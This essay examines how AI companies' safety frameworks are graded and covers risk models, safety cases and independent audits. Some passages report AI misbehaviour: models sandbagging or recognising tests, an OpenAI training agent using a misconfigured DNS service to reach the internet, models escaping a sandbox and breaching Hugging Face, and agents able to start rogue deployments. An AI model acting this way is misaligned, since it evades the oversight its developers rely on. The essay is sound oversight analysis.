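An invented example shows why the first two questions matter even to a company with excellent safeguards. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability. There is a 10% chance that the company never thought of this ability. If it did, there is a 10% chance that its tests miss the ability, and if the tests find it, there is a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. The chance that the ability goes uncontained is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Perfect safeguards would reduce this only to 19%, because the company could not apply them to abilities it hadn't foreseen or detected.

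Collman and colleagues say the frameworks almost entirely fail to address these questions. They compare frontier AI development to walking through a minefield, where you need to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones you still can't detect. They find that most frameworks attempt the first, a few make some progress on the second, and the third is largely missing.

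Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the risk well enough. The same policy required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues say these positions are inconsistent. A company could reasonably leave persuasion out if it had shown that the risk was small, but not understanding the risk is a reason for more caution.

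They find a similar overconfidence in how companies treat tests. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, but a model that fails may have underperformed on purpose, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. A test therefore shows only the least a model can do. Yet several frameworks refer to models "reaching" a threshold when the company can only know whether it believes a model has reached it. The authors make the point by inserting the missing words, such as "we believe", into the companies' sentences.

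This is what they mean by unreasonable confidence. No company says outright that it has found every serious danger, but its plan would be adequate only if it had found nearly all of them. They also think the companies have a motive to leave out an estimate of total risk, because an honest one might frighten investors and prompt governments to intervene. The motive is plausible, but the essay offers no direct evidence that it explains the omissions, and its authors say they can only guess at the mix of causes.

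This criticism is about the frameworks, but it applies to rubrics too. SaferAI has criteria for whether a company looks for unknown risks, both before and after releasing a model, and they make up a little over 6% of the marks. But these criteria still assess whether a process exists. None of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers whether a company has estimated its total risk, including the risk from dangers it hasn't identified. Even the criterion closest to an adequacy test covers only the risk domains that the company has listed.

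OpenAI no longer has its early process for finding new categories of risk, which SaferAI counts as a gap. Collman and colleagues welcomed that process but thought it was far from enough, because a danger can do harm before anyone identifies it. They wanted protection that would work in the meantime.

How much this matters depends on how large the unlisted dangers are, which is very hard to know. The lists were certainly incomplete in early 2025. Google DeepMind and xAI have since added harmful manipulation to their frameworks, which supports the essay's argument that earlier versions had gaps but also shows that companies can fill some of them before a disaster. Collman and colleagues believe that superhuman AI would most likely end in catastrophe, and someone who doesn't share that belief will probably expect the remaining gaps to be smaller. Collman and colleagues reply that much milder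 fears should be enough to make the gaps worrying.

### The complaint in 2023

Some of these objections date back to the first grades. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares reviewed the same six policies as the Cambridge group and judged that none met a standard of "minimal adequacy". He would have given every company an F, though he rated some much higher than others. He pointed out that the Cambridge reviewers had asked only whether the policies did what the UK government requested, not whether they were good.

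The two reviews ranked the policies in largely the same order, with Anthropic first, Amazon fifth and Meta last in both. They set different pass marks, so Anthropic got a B from one and an F from the other. A rubric could therefore rank policies quite well without showing whether the best one is good enough.

Soares's F isn't much of a test of the documents either. He thought any technical work towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk, so he would have failed any policy that allowed a company to continue that work, however well written the policy was.

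Another objection at the time was that the Cambridge percentages amounted to grading on a curve, one answer at a time. The harm a model can do doesn't shrink because other companies' policies are worse, and a set of decent answers may not add up to a plan that works. The objection about the curve is slightly unfair if taken literally, because the reviewers scored each company against a fixed list, not against its competitors. But the list did depend on what seemed achievable in 2023. SaferAI partly addresses this by using standards from older industries. It still grades one answer at a time, as does any rubric that adds up separate criteria.

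Matthew Gray, who contributed to the MIRI post and had read the policies more closely than Soares, had a more practical complaint that there wasn't much to evaluate unless a company resisted the questions or said something plainly foolish. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, and Gray couldn't see what a grader should conclude from the difference. He thought a meaningful evaluation would also need the companies' track records.

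### What the graders can reply

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can hardly be accused of certifying safety, because SaferAI's best mark is 34% and the Institute's best overall grade is a C+. But this defence depends on the rubric, since the Cambridge group gave Anthropic 82% for a policy that Soares failed.

SaferAI also publishes its reasoning. Its explanation of the 75% score is part of how readers know that Anthropic limited its audits to procedure. Anyone who thinks that restriction deserves 25% can change the score and recalculate the total.

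SaferAI doesn't claim to certify anything, and it warns that it might overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and then fails to keep them. It says outsiders can't identify such a company without independent audits.

These are good answers to the charge that the graders mislead people, but they are a weaker defence of the rubrics, because low marks guard against false confidence only while they stay low. A company could raise its score considerably by copying its competitors' best provisions into its own framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this could improve safety substantially, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The critics' main point is that nobody has justified that assumption, since a company can add a provision to a document without changing anything else.

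The critics also rely on documents. Collman and colleagues read five public frameworks and inferred that the gaps in them reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans. Soares judged six policies after what the post calls a skim, but also insisted that companies' behaviour matters more than their written answers. So these critics mostly object to the criteria, not to judging a company by what it publishes. They would rather check whether a company has estimated the remaining risk than whether it has a committee.

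Collman and colleagues mostly agree with SaferAI on the facts. Both found that no company had said what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and that there was very little protection against unknown risks. Their inference has the same weakness as SaferAI's, since a company might have estimated its total risk and kept the figure private. They respond by inviting the companies to publish their estimates, and predict that the numbers would not stand up to scrutiny.

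## The case for adding tests of whether safeguards suffice

Collman and colleagues wanted companies to estimate the risk that remains once their safeguards are in place. A rubric could encourage this by reserving marks for companies that show their safeguards are enough. Graders can test for this in four main ways: judging the reasoning behind a framework, checking a numerical estimate of the remaining risk, reviewing a safety case, or setting minimum requirements that a company can't offset with high marks elsewhere.

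### Why test results aren't enough

A test result is evidence of safety only if the company can explain why a dangerous model would have scored differently. Rewarding companies just for publishing their results might seem simpler, but it wouldn't require that explanation.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave concrete conditions that would have disproved the company's conclusions about its model's abilities.

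Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities in this area, but its report compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The model might still have been safe to release, because answering questions about a laboratory protocol is much easier than carrying one out, but the company needs to make that argument and give evidence for it.

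The version of a test can also change how models compare. On a multiple-choice virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's makers recommended, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

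By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer use low test scores to argue that the model was too weak to do serious harm, so the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards.

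### Credibility and robustness

Alaga and colleagues' rubric already allows for this kind of argument. Under its credibility criterion, graders judge how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, which is very close to the definition of adequacy. The criterion's three indicators are causal pathways, empirical evidence and expert opinion.

A causal pathway is a chain of steps from what the company does to an acceptable level of risk. Suppose a company promises to test its models for help with biological weapons and to put a filter on any model that crosses its threshold. A grader could write out the pathway like this:

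1. The tests detect the dangerous ability before release.
2. The company has the filter working by then.
3. The filter stops nearly everyone who tries to misuse the model.
4. The few who get past it cause too little harm to exceed the limit.

The grader then looks for evidence for each step. Outside testers could attack the filter to test the third step, and an experiment comparing novices with and without the model could help test the fourth. Good evidence for the first three steps wouldn't be enough, because a very dangerous model could exceed the limit even if only a few people got past the filter. Finally, the grader finds out whether experts believe the pathway. Alaga and colleagues give this less weight than experiments, since experts might disagree, and might be biased even if they agreed.

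A framework's credibility doesn't depend on following current best practice. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If they are right, a company's framework could include every practice its competitors use and still deserve an F.

The robustness criterion covers what happens if part of the pathway is wrong. A company can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, or by making them stronger than it thinks necessary. It can also combine complementary methods, and stress-test the framework by listing worst cases and checking whether the safeguards would hold in each. In the example, a grader might suppose that the tests miss the dangerous ability. The company would then never switch on its filter, so the framework would fail this stress test. Filtering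 every model would pass it, but might block a lot of legitimate biology. Alaga and colleagues warn that the reduction in risk may not justify some robustness measures.

They also say these criteria are hard to measure. Applying phrases such as "adequate safety margins" depends mostly on the grader's judgement, and few people have the expertise to judge well. The best evidence often doesn't exist yet, because safety frameworks are new and academic publishing is slow. Findings from other industries may not apply to AI. They think the vagueness is partly a strength, since nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. The fourth step in the example is especially hard to judge in words alone, because "too little harm" has to be defined with a number.

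### From attempts to expected harm

Campos and colleagues propose pairing levels of danger with safeguards, which could give graders a test of whether safeguards suffice. Any two of the risk tolerance, the level of danger and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. So a company that has fixed its tolerance and can't strengthen its safeguards has to limit how capable its models become to stay within it. Campos and colleagues think this is usually the case, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks.

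In a fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the company must reach the third of RAND's security levels to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. A grader would first check that the company has stated the test score, the security level and the risk limit, which fewer companies do than one might expect. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 25% for its danger thresholds because it named categories of tests without saying which tests it would use or what scores would be too high. The grader would then check the risk model that connects the score, the security level and the risk limit.

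*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple formula for such models. Expected harm is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The harm the AI adds is this total minus the harm that people would have caused without it.

Here is a biological misuse scenario in which all the numbers are invented. A company has set a limit of 25 expected additional deaths per year, and estimates that:

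- 50 people a year try to use its model to make a biological weapon.
- The safeguards fail to stop 4% of them.
- For those who get through, the model raises the chance of a successful attack by 1 percentage point.
- A successful attack kills 1,000 people on average.

The expected number of additional deaths per year is

50 × 0.04 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20.

The company is within its limit. But the third estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on how much a chatbot helps with practical laboratory work. If the model raises the chance of success by 3 points, the company is well over the limit:

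| | Original estimate | More help from the model | Twice as many attempts | More help, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Share the safeguards miss | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Added chance of success | 1 point | 3 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Expected additional deaths per year | 20 | 60 | 40 | 22.5 |
| Limit of 25 | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded | Met |

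The last column shows that a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards to stay under the same limit. A cautious grader could also add a safety margin for uncertainty. If the added chance of success might plausibly be as high as 5 points, the safeguards could miss at most 1% of attempts.

The company can estimate the 4% figure using a method from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). The developer tests how long it takes to find a way through the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that much time. If it takes about 200 hours and only 4% of would-be attackers would persist that long, the safeguards fail to stop that 4%. Counting how many dangerous questions the model refuses can't produce this figure alone, because a determined user can keep rewording them.

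The expected harm also depends on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public uses the model through the company's servers. The factor can be higher if anyone can download the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. In the example, a factor of 2 would bring the expected deaths from the same model to 40 a year, which is above the company's limit.

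An expected number of deaths can also hide how bad the worst case is. A 2% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people gives 20 expected deaths, and so does a 1 in 50,000 chance of one that kills a million. A society might well tolerate one of these risks and not the other, so adequacy requires a separate probability limit for each severity of harm.

### Who sets the limit

In the example, the company chose the figure of 25 deaths, and it has an obvious interest in choosing a generous number. Campos and colleagues agree that companies shouldn't have the final say, and want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight. Until regulators set such a limit for AI, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish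 their own limits after consulting the public, and to justify any that differ from those in other industries.

A risk limit for each company may also be too weak to protect the public. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is nearly 10%. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so someone would have to divide it among companies.

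Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard with a shared method of measurement. Every company would have to meet it, and any company could choose a stricter one. They argue that without a minimum, a company with strict thresholds comes under pressure to match a competitor with looser ones. The laws in California and New York provide part of such a standard by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but they don't set an acceptable probability for one.

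Graders could test each framework against several limits and publish all the results, without waiting for a law to set one. The invented company would pass with a limit of 25 expected deaths a year and fail with a limit of 10, and readers could decide which limit they found acceptable.

### Uncertain numbers and divided graders

A more serious objection is that the numbers are mostly guesses, so a result such as "20 deaths" looks far more precise than it is. Anterola and colleagues' work partly supports this. They put global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, based on a study whose 90% confidence interval ran from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate. They describe their other inputs, such as the number of attacks and the chance of success, as their own illustrative estimates. For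 biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical floor.

Campos and colleagues also concede that current methods can't rigorously show that safeguards of a given strength keep risk below the tolerance. So graders can't yet use the approach to reach a reliable verdict on the most serious risks.

Its defenders reasonably reply that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses. A company that releases a model with a particular filter has implicitly decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. Writing down the estimate lets outsiders see which assumption matters most. In the example, an experiment to measure how much the model helps novices would be more useful than another review of the company's committees. Where the evidence is too thin for an estimate, as it was for biological weapons, a grader can record that the company hasn't shown its safeguards to be adequate.

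Graders will still disagree about the inputs. Suppose five of them estimate that the model raises the chance of success by 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 4 points. The company passes if the rubric uses the median of 1 point, which gives 20 expected deaths a year, but fails if it uses the mean of 1.7 points, which gives 34. The rubric would have to specify which average to use before anyone saw the estimates, and graders should publish the whole range.

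A good procedure can reduce disagreement between graders. For most of the tests they examined, Reed and colleagues had two analysts apply the checklist separately and write down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the differences, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Alaga and colleagues suggest a similar method, Delphi studies, but warn that participants may move towards the view of the best-known expert rather than the best argument. Graders also disagree about procedural scores, as METR and SaferAI did about evaluation frequency.

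### Safety cases

A risk model usually estimates the risk from one route to harm. A safety case combines such estimates with other evidence into an argument about a whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

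A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A reviewer can attack all three, as in this case for the company in the earlier example:

| Part | What the company offers | How a reviewer could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model adds fewer than 25 expected deaths a year through biological attacks by users | The claim leaves out people who steal the model |
| Argument | Few people try, the safeguards stop 96% of them, and the rest gain little | Users who get through may share their method, so the safeguards would soon stop far fewer |
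| Evidence | Testers needed about 200 hours to get past the safeguards | The testers may have been less skilled than real attackers |

The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one template that presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. The three model reports from 2025 had much the same gap.

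A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an example case about AI agents at a company called RobotCorp. RobotCorp claims that agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans. The defeater is that an agent might act too fast for the overseers to respond and so wouldn't need stealth. The table rates this problem as high and lists it as "acknowledged, unresolved". Another defeater is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing its abilities with a human's could understate the risk.

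A grader could use such a table. For each defeater, the company would have to show that it is false, or that the risk stays below the limit even if it is true. Any honest case will leave some defeaters open, and that doesn't mean the case will fail. A grader should therefore worry more about a single open defeater that could push the risk over the limit than about a dozen minor ones.

AI companies have cautiously started to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their frameworks, though Google DeepMind no longer firmly commits to updating its own. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an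 "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

OpenAI described its review process in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model goes through three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. It can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

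An incident two months earlier shows the kinds of claims a reviewer should check. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI could have correctly claimed that it would notice quickly, but not that models in training couldn't reach the internet or that it would stop the model quickly.

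OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking. Its monitoring now stops a job automatically when it detects a connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A reviewer can test these specific claims. But both the automatic stop and the order to halt depend on a person or system noticing the problem, so the reviewer would also want evidence about connections the monitoring misses.

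### Cases that confirm a decision

A company usually writes its own safety case and wants to release the model. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a conclusion the company has already reached. Critics make the same complaint about rubrics, so it applies both to rubrics and to one of the proposed remedies for them.

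*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how the bias could work in AI. A developer that wants to show its model can't carry out cyberattacks might test it on tasks that are unlikely to bring out the ability. Even without dishonesty, overconfidence, groupthink and deference to senior colleagues could lead its staff to choose such tests.

The paper's main remedy is to have people argue against the case and look for ways it could be wrong, including evaluators biasing the tasks under pressure. This works much better if the critics don't depend on the company's approval. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That is better than leaving everything to the team that built the model, but a grader should give more credit for reviewers from outside the company.

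Feakins and colleagues also think many AI safety cases come too late, because they focus on the decision to release a finished model. By then the company has already paid to develop it and has the most reason to want a favourable answer. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and update it until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions throughout their design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the case. An AI developer that started early could change its training methods in response to a worrying result, instead of looking for an argument that the finished model is safe anyway.

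Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They may be right about the method, but Greenblatt's worry could still apply to the documents companies produce. A company could partly guard against this problem by publishing, before testing, which results would change its conclusion. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined did this concretely.

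### Minimums instead of averages

Adding adequacy tests to a rubric would achieve little if a company could make up for failing them with good marks for governance. One solution, mentioned by Alaga and colleagues, is to multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of averaging them. Suppose one company scores 10% for effectiveness and 90% for each of the other two, while a second scores 60% for all three. The first company has the higher average, 63% to 60%, but the lower product, about 8% to 22%.

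The suggested formula multiplies the category grades together and gives each a weight, but the weights have no effect on the ranking. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every company's score, so their order stays the same. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to raise its grade to a power, such as by squaring it. Even a well-designed formula can only be used to compare companies, not to show whether the best of them is good enough.

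A pass-or-fail minimum would test more directly whether safeguards suffice. Companies already make decisions this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches a Critical threshold, the same requirement also applies during development. The rule has the right structure, but it needs a definition of "sufficiently". Campos and colleagues' rule for pausing development is stricter because it depends on whether safeguards reach a stated strength.

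Combining the proposals gives a list of minimums that a grader could check in order:

1. The company states the highest yearly probability it will accept for each severity of harm.
2. It specifies how strong its safeguards must be at each capability threshold.
3. A risk model shows that this strength keeps the risk below the limit, even with pessimistic inputs.
4. Tests show that the actual safeguards are that strong.
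5. Independent reviewers find no unanswered defeater that would push the risk over the limit.

Every company in SaferAI's study would have failed at the first step, because none had a risk tolerance that gave numbers for both severity and probability. That would make the overall result useless for comparing companies, and a company that expected to fail whatever it did would have little reason to improve. Graders could address this by publishing the result for each minimum alongside the procedural scores. They should also distinguish a company that hasn't shown its safeguards to be adequate from one whose safeguards are known to be inadequate. The first company's risk might be low even if it can't yet demonstrate that, while the second should stop.

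A hard limit would bring back some of the problems with uncertain numbers. The invented company would pass with an estimate of 24 deaths and fail with 26, though nobody could tell those two levels of risk apart. It would also have a strong incentive to choose the inputs that gave 24. Requiring pessimistic inputs would help only if somebody other than the company chose them.

A company could meet the first two minimums by editing its framework, but for the other three it would need experiments on its models and safeguards, and reviewers with enough access to check them.

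## The case that no grade of a document can show adequacy

A grader who has only a published framework can't run experiments on the company's models or question its staff. The most sceptical critics of rubrics think that better criteria can't solve this problem, and that no grade of a published text could show that the safeguards are enough.

### Two companies with the same framework

The argument has five steps:

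1. Whether a framework is adequate depends on what the company's models can do, how well its safeguards work, who tries to misuse the models, and how staff apply the rules.
2. The published text doesn't settle any of these. It can require a filter, for example, but nobody can learn from it how often the filter fails.
3. Two companies could therefore publish word-for-word identical frameworks, one adequate and the other not.
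4. Graders who apply a document-level rubric consistently must give identical documents the same grade.
5. So the grade can't show whether either framework is adequate.

Suppose two companies promise to test their models for help with biological weapons, filter requests to any model that crosses a threshold, and have outsiders attack the filter once a year. Both keep every promise. They face the same attackers as the invented company in the previous section, and their models are as dangerous as that company's. The first company's filter also performs the same, missing 4% of attackers and leaving 20 expected additional deaths a year. The second company's filter misses 12% and leaves 60, so only the first company is within the limit of 25.

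Judging a framework's adequacy means assuming that the company follows it, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone breaking the rules. But the rules leave many choices open. If they require outsiders to attack the filter, one company might hire skilled testers for two months and the other might hire beginners for a day, and both would have complied.

Promising a result, such as never releasing a model that adds more than 25 expected deaths a year, wouldn't solve the problem. A company that kept this promise would be within the limit by definition. But keeping it reliably requires measuring the risk, and the promise alone wouldn't give a grader evidence that the company can do that.

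The argument rules out proof of adequacy, but a good grade could still be evidence of it. As with the individual features discussed earlier, nobody can measure how strong that evidence is without already knowing which frameworks are adequate.

### Secrecy and constant change

Anthropic disclosed a gap between its policy and its practice in August 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report: 11 months without bio classifiers*, the company's bioweapon classifiers, which filter dangerous biological content, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. The gap doesn't show that anyone misused the models, and contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous users. But a grader could have studied Anthropic's policy throughout those months without learning that the filters were off.

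Publishing more would help only up to a point. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. A list of the questions that get past a filter would be excellent evidence about the filter but also very useful to an attacker.

AI systems also change much faster than policies. A company can give a model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users to a different model without editing its framework. Even detailed reports go out of date. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long.

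Companies can see more than the published text of their frameworks, but even they may not know how well the frameworks and safeguards work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes risk management frameworks worldwide as still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

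### Auditing as a remedy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use deep, secure access to non-public information to examine companies. Its 48 listed authors include Anderljung, who helped write the first rubric described above, and Murray, who worked on SaferAI's study. Not every author endorses every claim, but some people who build rubrics evidently agree that rubrics aren't enough.

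They give two main reasons why transparency can't replace auditing. Many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor could be right about one part and still be wrong about the overall risk. This could happen in four ways:

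- The auditor examines the main public product while a riskier model is in use inside the company.
- The company changes the system's settings after the audit.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination isn't. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps.
- The public product is secure but the storage for the model's weights isn't, so a thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

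Auditors would need at least to be able to query the system freely. For stronger conclusions they would need the model's weights, versions with the safeguards removed, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would also need records of how the company uses its computing power, which could expose a training run the company hadn't disclosed. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it.

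*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also notes a gap between the secure auditing arrangements that are possible and those companies have in place.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can range from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

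| Level | Time and access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers could draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
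| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal records and staff in several departments | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its rule for releasing this model | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
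| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company complies with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors still accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they have some of the same problem as the rubric graders. At the second level, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one in use. A second-level audit would reveal the difference between the two invented companies, provided the auditors sampled the filter.

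Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with enough investment. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels. These are small sums for the largest AI companies, so a shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to share secrets are probably bigger obstacles.

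### What reviewers with access found in 2026

METR did most of the published work of this kind in 2026. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports help test the sceptics' argument because METR could compare the reports with some of the evidence behind them.

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The model had done too well on most of the company's tests of autonomy for those tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance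 was 49% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 participants had first given other answers. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. It based its conclusion largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of sabotage by the same model was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the report's supporting claims were weak. It said it would have been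 less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

These reviews only partly support the sceptics. METR needed inside access to discover the missing survey answer, but much of its confidence came from a model that anyone could use. A few uneventful months are weak evidence about rare catastrophes but better evidence about ability, since many people would probably have noticed if a widely used model could replace researchers. But outsiders can't observe a model that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's August report covers a model identified only as "Model 2", and Mowshowitz could only guess why the company had not released it.

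Access matters more for safeguards that operate inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first assessment in which an outsider worked with a developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Even a careful reading of Anthropic's policy would not have uncovered them. In October, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

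Investigators who work on site at a company may still not get enough evidence. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

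In a broader exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. A grader could not have reached this conclusion about the companies' actual state from their frameworks.

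### One threshold, two readings

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. This criterion is unusually specific, so it would probably score well on most rubrics.

In early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation, and based this conclusion on the public version of its findings without having seen the confidential one. Cotra and Anthropic applied the same written threshold but disagreed about how fast research inside the company was going.

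METR had investigated that question with extensive access. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low, but those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up.

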